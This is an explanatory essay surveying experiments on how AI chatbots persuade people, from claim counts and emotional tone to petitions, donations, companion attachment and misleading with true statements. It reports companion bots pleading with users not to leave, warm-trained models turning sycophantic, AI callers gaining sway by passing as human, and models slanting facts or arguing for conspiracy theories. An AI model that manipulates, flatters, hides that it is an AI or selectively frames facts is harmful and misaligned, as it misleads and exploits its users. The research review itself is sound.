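Hackenburg and colleagues found an even closer link in 2026. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of claims was measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

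Once the researchers took claims into account, AI's remaining lead over humans was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. That calculation excluded the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a human. On this evidence, the experts lost mainly because they supplied fewer facts, and a rule against emotional language would not have helped them.

But a correlation across 13 group averages can be very high without showing what causes what. The researchers never varied the number of claims by itself. A prompt that produces more claims also changes which claims the model makes, how long its messages are and how it sounds. Several of their own results show that the number of claims doesn't fully explain how persuasive the messages are.

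The social norms strategy is the clearest case. In the final 2025 experiment, it produced 12.0 claims per conversation, almost as many as the mixed strategy's 12.4, yet people who talked to the mixed-strategy model ended up 2.8 points more favourable. The basic prompt was also more persuasive than social norms, with about a third as many claims. The number of Mill Road residents who support a 20 mph limit may count as a fact, but it apparently persuades their neighbours less than facts about what the limit would do.

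Training for persuasion provides similar evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent the participant that reply. For the open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as better choice of facts, clearer explanation or a more appealing tone. If tone contributed, a rule requiring unemotional text would remove some of the gain, but the published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

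A comparison between humans and AI in the 2026 experiments leaves more room for the manner of writing to matter. After coaching, the elite debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, 54% more than before. The AI restricted to human length and speed made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters therefore achieved more with each claim, perhaps because they chose better ones or because something about how they wrote made people more receptive.

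When the researchers restricted the speed and length of the AI's replies, participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Participants also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4, although the researchers had not told the AI to be colder. Some of the warmth people perceive in a chatbot may therefore come from full, quick answers, and a rule that deletes sympathetic phrases would not remove it.

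### Why might more facts persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, but their data cannot show which is correct. The first is that each claim adds a little evidence and so persuades people a little more. The second is that a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular person. One Mill Road resident may care about stopping distances and another about traffic noise, and a message with 30 facts has a good chance of covering both. The third is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a cue effect that dual-process theory allows for.

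Some evidence suggests that people think about what they read. In *Just the facts*, the debunking worked better on people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. If the number of facts alone persuaded people, that willingness should not matter. The concise version of the conversation also worked, so a large number of facts was not necessary, at least for conspiracy beliefs. If people merely counted claims, the social norms strategy should also have done about as well as the mixed one.

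Other evidence fits the cue explanation better. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they felt they had learned. Across the eight strategies, this feeling correlated with persuasion at least as strongly as the number of claims did (0.90 against 0.77, though both estimates are uncertain). People can feel that they have learned a lot from a rapid series of statistics without having weighed any of them. Participants in the 2026 experiments were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which would be surprising if they had evaluated the claims carefully.

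Both processes probably occur, and their balance varies with the person and the topic. Which one dominates makes little difference to the restriction, because unemotional text can carry as many claims as any other text. It matters more to how harmful the remaining persuasion would be. A reader who changes her mind after weighing good evidence has not obviously been harmed, but one who gives in to a pile of numbers may have been.

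### Confidence and clarity

A style can persuade without being emotional. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with people who earned bonuses for swaying others' quiz answers. The model was more persuasive, and part of its lead was statistically linked to its use of maximisers, words such as "completely" and "absolutely" that express total conviction. In an Oxford-style debate study, raters also scored a language model higher on clarity and confidence, but about equal on most aspects of substance.

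If text persuades by sounding confident, the proposed restriction would not prevent that. It would rule out "I care about you both" but allow "A 20 mph limit will prevent serious injuries on Mill Road", which contains no emotion or expression of doubt. To prevent such sentences, a regulator would need another rule requiring the model to state how certain each claim is.

The 2026 experiments cast doubt on how much these words matter. Hackenburg and colleagues counted maximisers, boosters (milder intensifiers such as "very") and hedges such as "perhaps". The AI used fewer of all three than the human persuaders did, and its lead did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for these differences. So the AI that beat champion debaters already wrote in a style close to what a ban on emotional language would produce.

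Both findings may be right. Someone unsure of a quiz answer has little to judge by except how sure the other party seems, while someone discussing a policy for 14 minutes has much more to react to. It is also possible that maximisers in the quiz conversations accompanied better arguments, since nobody assigned the confident words at random.

### Would a machine-like manner lower resistance?

Taking out the emotion could even make a system more persuasive in one respect, because a warm persona can alert readers that someone is trying to persuade them. A person who receives a warm appeal about Mill Road may suspect a campaigner and start looking for objections, but may read a flat list of stopping distances as though it came from a reference book. Experiments by Tomaino suggest that people argue back less when they believe they are talking to an AI.

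Researchers have sometimes encouraged this impression. Before their experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although they had instructed it to promote either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They did not run a version without this assurance, so its effect is unknown. But a company that advertised a chatbot as "emotion-free" would give its users much the same assurance.

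However, lower resistance to machines cannot be the main reason AI persuades people. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 participants, found that debunking conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. The conversations in *Just the facts* also worked when participants knew the AI was trying to change their minds, which should have put them on guard.

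Tomaino's finding also concerns what people believe they are talking to, rather than tone. Most chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine, however warmly it writes, so a flatter style might change little for them. The backfire is more likely where the writer's identity is unclear, as in an online forum, or where users have come to treat a friendly chatbot as something like a person. An experiment to measure it would need to vary the tone and the label separately, with some people reading warm text from a declared AI and others reading the same facts in neutral prose from an apparent human.

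## What influence depends on emotion, voice or a persona?

The evidence that facts persuade better than feelings comes almost entirely from studies that measured opinions rather than actions. A Mill Road resident who comes to favour the 20 mph limit may never sign a petition for it. Emotion may matter more for winning signatures, money or a user's loyalty than for winning agreement, so a rule against emotional language might reduce that kind of influence more.

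### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants had a written conversation, about seven minutes long on average, with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition. The petitions' topics included child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead.

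The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a fairly strong link is still possible. A rough calculation gives a 95% range of about −0.5 to 0.6 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

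The results for the information prompt are more informative, because in both experiments it changed attitudes more but had no advantage in getting people to sign. In the first experiment, facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but the two approaches got people to sign about equally often. In the second, facts about the issue were the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting people to sign.

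The table shows the eight strategies from the second experiment. The last column applies the definition of affect-free output to each one.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Increase in signing, in points | Would an affect-free rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 | In part |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 | No |
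| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 | No |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid images and talk of injustice | Between 16.2 and 20.6 | Yes |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 | Yes |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 | Probably not |
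| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 | No |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 | No |

The groups were about equal in size and the overall average was 19.7, so the four strategies in the middle averaged about 19 points. Emotional activation therefore probably beat facts about the issue by a few points, and the difference can't be more than 4.4.

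The two best single strategies need no emotional language. "The petition takes two minutes, and you could sign it when you get home tonight" is a plain sentence about timing. On these figures, a campaigner who gave up emotional appeals and helped people plan instead would lose 2.5 of the 23.7 points, and one who stuck to facts about the issue would keep just over two thirds of the effect.

Facts seem to matter less for action than for opinion, but emotion is only one of several things that can take their place. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different tasks. In their data, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who did. A resident who already wants the lower speed limit learns little from another fact about stopping distances, and may only need a reason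 to act today.

PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research suggesting that outrage helps petitions circulate but may not make people sign them.

The main weakness of the petition experiments is that people give up very little by signing. The experiments did not test decisions that involve fear or sacrifice, such as joining a risky protest, where emotion might matter more.

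### Donating money

Facts about impact were very effective when Hackenburg and colleagues tested them with real money. In the last of their 2026 experiments comparing AI with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm whose staff had already lost to AI at changing attitudes. The researchers chose a cause the firm knew well, Save the Children, for which it had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023.

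Participants chatted by text with either the AI or a canvasser, usually for about ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the AI to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). Much of this difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 percentage points more of their bonus.

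Afterwards, participants rated their partner on seven possible reasons for giving, which matched the single strategies in the table above. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its lead on emotional activation was smaller than its three largest leads, which were for making a plan (15.0 points out of 100), building commitment (12.6) and showing impact (10.3).

One explanation is that facts about impact move people even when stated plainly. A statement of how many meals a pound buys has no emotional words, but a reader may picture a child eating one of those meals.

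The ratings are weak evidence for this, though. The AI was free to write warmly, and people who have just given money may rate their partner highly on everything.

When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Even a short-lived effect is enough for a fundraiser who asks for the money at the end of the chat.

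### Voice and video

The petition and donation experiments used only text, so they can't show what a voice or a face would add. In ordinary political messages, a voice and a face seem to add little. A 2021 study by Wittenberg and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that video persuaded people only slightly more than text did.

*Listen for a change?*, a field experiment by Santoro and colleagues (2025), found that high-quality, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive either, though many people regard good listening as central to face-to-face persuasion. According to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, listening improved the connection between the two people, but what the persuader said, particularly personal stories, may matter more than how they said it. This agrees with the weak results for deep canvassing by AI,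 although the listeners here were human.

A more recent experiment found a clearer advantage for voice and faces. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups spoke with an animated character about sustainable shopping. The characters were a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed with a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after, everyone chose between a product with less packaging and a conventional one at the same price, in four categories including soap and snacks.

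The most useful comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had a neutral personality and the same facts. People who spoke with the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed with the chatbot (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The text chatbot had no effect compared with no conversation, so a text-only rule would have removed the whole effect on this task.

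However, the text chatbot was a weak persuader by design. It could mention a comparison with refill packs once, and otherwise gave figures only when someone asked for them, so it could not use the large number of claims that seems to make written AI so persuasive. A text chatbot that persuades more actively can change choices a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked one of five books, so about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. With a chatbot set up to persuade them, 61.2% did.

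The avatars' advantage was also narrow. The unnamed woman did not change environmental attitudes significantly more than the text chatbot did, and none of the characters made people more willing to donate or to share climate information. The shopping task was a simulation, and nobody bought anything. The characters combined a face, a voice and spoken conversation, so it is unclear from the experiment which of these mattered.

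The whale results suggest that a persona can add to the persuasive effect of a voice and face. The whale spoke warmly, in the first person, about its Arctic home and its pod. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to it were 0.41 points more pro-environmental afterward than the text group, and 0.31 points more than people who talked to the unnamed woman. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did not test a text-only whale. Its story would work in writing, so a text-only rule might not remove this effect, but a rule against personas and emotional language would.

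There is little evidence on AI voices without faces. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI changed people's views more than control conversations did, both in text and in audio. But the audio group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they listened, so we can't tell from this study whether the voice added anything.

### Being taken for a person

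Some influence may depend on people believing that they are dealing with a real person. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied phone calls from a Chinese lender to people who had missed a loan payment. The lender randomly assigned borrowers either to an AI caller for the first five days and human callers after that, or to human callers throughout.

The AI did much worse than human callers, although it had a voice. In the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were also less likely to keep it. By the fifth day, the value of the repayments was 12 points lower as a share of the debt. Human callers then closed most of that gap, but 0.8 points remained at day 30, and the gap barely narrowed over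 the next 11 months.

The AI dated from around 2021 and was primitive by current standards. Its conversations were 31 seconds shorter than those of human callers. A modern system would surely handle the calls better, but Choi and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap, which better conversation might not fix. People may feel that they owe a machine nothing, and they may be less embarrassed to break a promise when no human is there to see it.

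If this is right, an AI could gain the missing influence by passing for a person. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Luo and colleagues (2019) that supports this. An AI caller sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but its success rate fell by 80% when it said at the start that it was an AI. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. The results may differ because sales calls and demands for money rely partly on manners and obligation, while a good argument works regardless of who makes it.

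Restricting an AI to plain, unemotional text would only indirectly affect influence that depends on a persona. An AI that can only type can still pretend to be human without using emotional language. Choi and colleagues mention research on text messages to borrowers, in which only messages that named the bank manager who had previously served the client improved repayment. Including the manager's name is not an emotional appeal. A ban on personas would stop an AI from inventing a bank manager, but requiring it to say that it is an AI would address the problem more directly.

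Text can also carry other social cues. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants talked with a persuasive AI while a second AI joined the discussion. They rated the persuasive AI as more persuasive when the second AI appeared to be won over than when it held out. Neither condition differed significantly from the control, so this is weak evidence that a second AI's apparent agreement increases persuasion. The results do suggest that its open disagreement reduces persuasion, but an operator who controls both systems can easily leave out the AI that disagrees.

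### Attachment over weeks

The best evidence that a cold style matters comes from longer experiments. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model behaved like a friend and measured how attached people became over a month.

They did this by changing the model's internal activity directly. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a trait, in this case seeking a relationship with the user. The researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activity as it wrote:

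adjusted activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1, its warmest setting, Llama-3.1-70B joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At λ = 0 it behaved normally, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The model works only in text, so this is close to the comparison that matters here, between text with and without warmth.

In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the design used emotional and personal topics, and the other half UK policy debates. The table shows how much higher the warm versions (λ above 0) scored than the cold ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

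| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | 7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Relying on it, for example by acting on its advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 |
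| Finding it helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |

A colder style therefore reduced attachment without making the model seem less helpful. A month of using the warm versions also did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. These are good reasons to limit warmth, regardless of its effect on persuasion.

The appeal of the warm versions faded, but people's attachment to them did not. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles dependence. They estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were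 also about emotional topics.

A month with the warm versions also made users 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, although the conversations were about other things. A single session had no such effect, so short experiments would miss this kind of persuasion. A rule against expressing feelings would probably reduce it. A truth constraint might also help, because some of the effect could come from the model's false claims about its own experiences.

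The reduction would depend on how strict the rule was. Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5 and was lower at full warmth, perhaps because people found an extremely affectionate machine unsettling, so a rule that banned only the most extravagant displays of affection could move a product closer to the peak. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so making ordinary chatbots much colder should reduce attachment. A rule for companion apps alone would miss most of the relevant use, because 68% of the participants who had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

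### What a cold style leaves in place

People became attached to the cold versions too. Over the month, participants in all groups grew sadder at the end of conversations, though the increase was steeper with the warm versions. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, with no significant difference between the warm and cold groups. At the coldest setting, 15.8% felt worse after the goodbye, compared with at most 3.5% at the other settings.

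What people talked about also affected their reliance on the AI more than its style did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters relied on it 8.6 points more than people who discussed policy, about three times the 2.7-point effect of warmth. Someone who talks to an AI about a divorce every evening may come to depend on it even if its replies are plain and unemotional. A rule about style does not prevent that, and a rule against personal subjects would also stop people from getting useful advice.

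An experiment with ChatGPT gives less support to the other half of the restriction. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some participants could only type, while others could only speak to ChatGPT, which answered in either a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive one.

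Voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer. Those who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for those with the professional voice and 6.16 for those with the expressive voice. Heavier users were also lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the month. But among people who spent the same amount of time with it, text users were slightly more dependent than voice users, by 0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for the professional voice and 0.11 for the expressive one.

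These small differences are hard to interpret. The kind of chatbot affected how long people used it, so comparing only people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment. The text version also kept ChatGPT's normal personality, while the professional voice was instructed to be more reserved, so the two differed in style as well as channel. According to *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026), a four-week trial with the same three modes found no significant effect of mode on loneliness or on time with other people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report, found that people who were already highly dependent became less so with the expressive voice than with text. None of this suggests that removing the voice would protect people from attachment, except perhaps by making them use the chatbot less.

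The two experiments had conflicting results on personal conversations. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned to personal conversations became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything, and among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. But participants answered set prompts, such as what they were most grateful for, which may be quite unlike discussing a real problem with a chatbot.

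### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps are a more direct example of emotional pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. In one experiment, participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of several replies. In one, the chatbot pleaded, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In others, it pressed the user to answer or appealed to their fear of missing out.

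A rule against emotional language would clearly forbid the plea. It would do less to stop appeals to the fear of missing out, which can work through curiosity. "There is one more result that you have not seen" contains no emotional language but gives the user a reason to stay. The plea and the appeal to missing out both work in text, so a text-only rule would stop neither.

Warmth can also affect the content of a model's answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes training models on answers rewritten to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a message to a trusted friend. The rewriting instructions said to keep every fact unchanged, but the trained models still became less reliable and more inclined to agree with users when they shouldn't. Removing warmth in training might therefore make a model more accurate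 as well as less endearing. Deleting the sympathetic phrases from a warm model's output would leave the errors in place.

### From attachment to influence

The experiments on attachment did not test whether someone could use it to sell a product or promote a candidate. Kirk and colleagues found that people relied slightly more on warm models, by a measure that included acting on their advice, but they did not have the models argue for anything and compare how much users changed their minds. A person who regards a chatbot as a friend would plausibly give its opinions more weight, as people do with human friends, but the size of that effect is unknown.

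Long contact does not always produce influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant subtly promoted a view on universal basic income while people used it for everyday tasks. This had little effect over eight weeks, while one open conversation about the subject shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations. But a companion that a lonely person talks to every night, and that raises politics only after a year, could be far more influential than an everyday tool. That is also where a ban on warmth could remove the most influence.

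## Can a system mislead with true statements in a neutral tone?

Suppose that researchers have published twenty studies of lower speed limits on roads like Mill Road. Ten suggest that a 20 mph limit reduces injuries, and ten suggest that it doesn't. The studies are independent and equally informative, so each favourable one doubles the odds that the limit works and each unfavourable one halves them. For a reader who starts with no opinion, at odds of 1 to 1:

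odds afterwards = 2^(number of favourable studies) ÷ 2^(number of unfavourable studies)

A reader who sees all twenty studies ends with the same odds she started with, 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. But a chatbot campaigning for the limit might describe five of the favourable studies and leave out the other fifteen. If she treats those five as all the evidence, her odds become 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

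Every sentence she read was true, and none needed emotional language. Neither a truth requirement nor a ban on emotional language would have prevented this selective disclosure.

She could correct for the selection if she knew that twenty studies exist and that the chatbot reports every favourable one. If it reported only five, she would conclude that the other fifteen were unfavourable, which gives odds of 1,024 to 1 against the limit. The chatbot would then do better to report all ten favourable studies, because she would infer that the other ten were unfavourable and return to 50%.

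She cannot make this correction without knowing how many studies exist. If the chatbot has reported every favourable study, five favourable studies mean odds of 32 to 1 when only five studies exist, 1 to 1 when ten exist and 1 to 1,024 when twenty exist.

### When scepticism forces disclosure

Economists have studied this problem since about 1980. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he may not misreport them, perhaps because of laws on truth in advertising. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman will disclose everything that matters to her decision. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

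The proof starts from the fact that the salesman can always show all his data. He will therefore be vague only when that leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the data would. If it sometimes left her with a better opinion, she would overestimate the product on average. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives doesn't overestimate on average, so he can't gain by being vague. She assumes that anything he withholds is bad for the product, so he does best to show everything.

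This result seems to support a truth constraint, because it means a ban on false statements can be enough to bring out the whole truth. But Milgrom points out that it depends on an extreme assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Someone talking to a chatbot about Mill Road usually can't do that. If the chatbot doesn't mention bus times, it may be hiding bad figures or have none. Later economic models show that this uncertainty lets people with bad news stay silent, because their silence looks the same as that of people with no news.

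Limited attention also weakens the result. Milgrom found that when the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman can report the most favourable ones. A sophisticated buyer allows for this by assuming that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one she has seen.

In the Mill Road example, suppose the reader knows that twenty studies exist and that the chatbot had room for only five. She learns only that at least five of the twenty were favourable, which is almost certain if the limit works and about 85% likely if it doesn't. Her estimate of the probability that the limit works should rise only from 50% to about 54%. A reader who ignores the selection would reach 97% from the same five studies.

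Many people seem too trusting when someone leaves information out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. A chatbot's users seldom get such feedback, since nobody tells them afterwards which studies it left out.

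A second chatbot that campaigned against the 20 mph limit could help. If it reported the ten unfavourable studies, a reader who heard both sides in full would be back at 50%. However, Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates is not generally enough when the person deciding is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It works better when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, but two chatbots from companies that both sell road signs might leave out the same facts. Most people also talk to one chatbot at a time.

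### A judge who knows the rules

Even a reader who understands the persuader perfectly can serve its purposes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without further evidence, she acquits. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

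The prosecutor must report the full outcome of his investigation honestly. But he decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the judge knows what he decided. If he chose an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

He can do better with a less informative one. Suppose the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so:

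- it incriminates all 30 guilty defendants
- it incriminates 70 × 3/7 = 30 innocent defendants
- it clears the other 40 innocent defendants

The judge therefore sees an incriminating report in 60 cases out of 100. Thirty of those 60 defendants are guilty, so after such a report she believes there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60% of all defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

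No investigation could lead the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Evidence that makes her more confident of guilt in some cases must make her less confident in others, so her belief that the defendant is guilty has to average 30% across all cases. She convicts only when that belief is at least 50%. If she convicts a share c of defendants, 0.5 × c can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6.

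The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. A fully informative investigation would have made her right every time.

A chatbot that looks things up for its users makes similar choices. It could search for injury figures from roads with lower speed limits, never search for the effect on bus times, and then honestly report everything it found. Requiring it to disclose all its findings would not change what it searched for. Its users would also be less able to correct for the omission than the judge, who knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation and allows for it.

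The 60% figure is an upper limit in a simplified case, where there are only two possibilities and the judge knows the starting probability and exactly how often each report appears. The discussion of persuasive AI in Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* includes the objection that defining all the possible states of the world would be impossible in most real cases. The example proves that honest reporting can persuade effectively, but it doesn't predict how much influence a real chatbot would have.

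### Paltering

A persuader can also mislead through what it includes. The chatbot might write that nobody was seriously hurt on nearby Elm Road in the year after its speed limit fell to 20. If nobody had been seriously hurt there in the previous ten years either, this true statement would falsely suggest that the lower limit reduced serious injuries.

Psychologists call misleading people with true statements paltering. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes paltering as active, unlike keeping quiet.

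*Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines paltering slightly differently, as making technically true statements while intentionally omitting key context. That definition comes from instructions for a language model that checks other models' answers, so a second AI might be used to catch paltering. But the checker would need to know about the ten earlier years on Elm Road, because it couldn't tell from the message alone that anything was missing.

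AI models change how they present facts even when nobody asks them to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios from areas such as finance, healthcare and education, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision. In one condition, the model was asked to summarise the facts neutrally. In the other, it was given the same facts and a role in an organisation that wanted a particular outcome, such as higher enrolment, but no instructions on how to achieve it.

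The models with a goal hardly ever left facts out. The largest average change on the researchers' measure of selection was 0.03, while omitting one more unfavourable fact would have scored 0.33. The models changed the order and the wording instead. They moved favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones in about 4% to 17% of comparisons, depending on the model. On a scale from −1 to 1, the wording shifted towards the organisation's goal by 0.15 to 0.30. For example, describing a maximum cost as "just $8,900" keeps the figure but makes it sound small.

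A strict rule about neutral style might remove the word "just", but it would not normally change the order of the facts. If the benefits come first, a reader who stops halfway through a summary may see only the benefits. However, Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether the summaries influenced anybody, and the changes in order were modest. The models also had only six facts to report, so they had little need to leave any out, while a chatbot covering twenty studies in a short conversation would have to.

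### Arguing for a false theory with accurate claims

The best evidence on how far true statements can mislead comes from Costello and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers accepted only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, so that belief could move in either direction. Participants then had a written conversation with an AI that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

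A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. The first three experiments used GPT-4o with different safeguards and instructions:

| Study | Model | Participants | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change in belief when AI argued against it | False claims when AI argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
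| 2 | Standard safeguards, free to invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 | Standard safeguards, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's own safeguards made little difference. The standard model tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the model without safeguards.

The truth constraint in Study 3 was a simple instruction telling the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". It reduced the increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left debunking almost as effective as before.

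Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, despite being asked to. In these conversations, it often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect in Study 2, or roughly 7.6 points. That means about 4 points of the 7.3-point reduction came from accurate arguments for the theories being weaker, and about 3 from the model declining or switching sides. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model switching sides, but this calculation suggests that switching explains a little less than half. The split is approximate because the model may have complied mainly when true facts could be made to fit the theory. In that case, accurate arguments for the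 other theories would have been weaker still.

Conspiracy theorists often argue from true statements. Someone who claims that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour can truthfully say that aircraft leave visible trails, that some governments pay for cloud seeding and that the CIA once ran secret experiments on mind control. None of these facts makes the theory likely, but a reader who doesn't know the ordinary explanation for the trails may think that together they support it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth of each claim may be only weakly related to the truth of the conclusion.

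Costello and colleagues also looked separately at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. In Study 2, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points in these conversations, almost as much as in the study as a whole, so allowing the model to lie apparently added little to its persuasiveness. In Study 3, belief rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter. These comparisons were not randomised, and theories with some truth in them may be easier to defend accurately.

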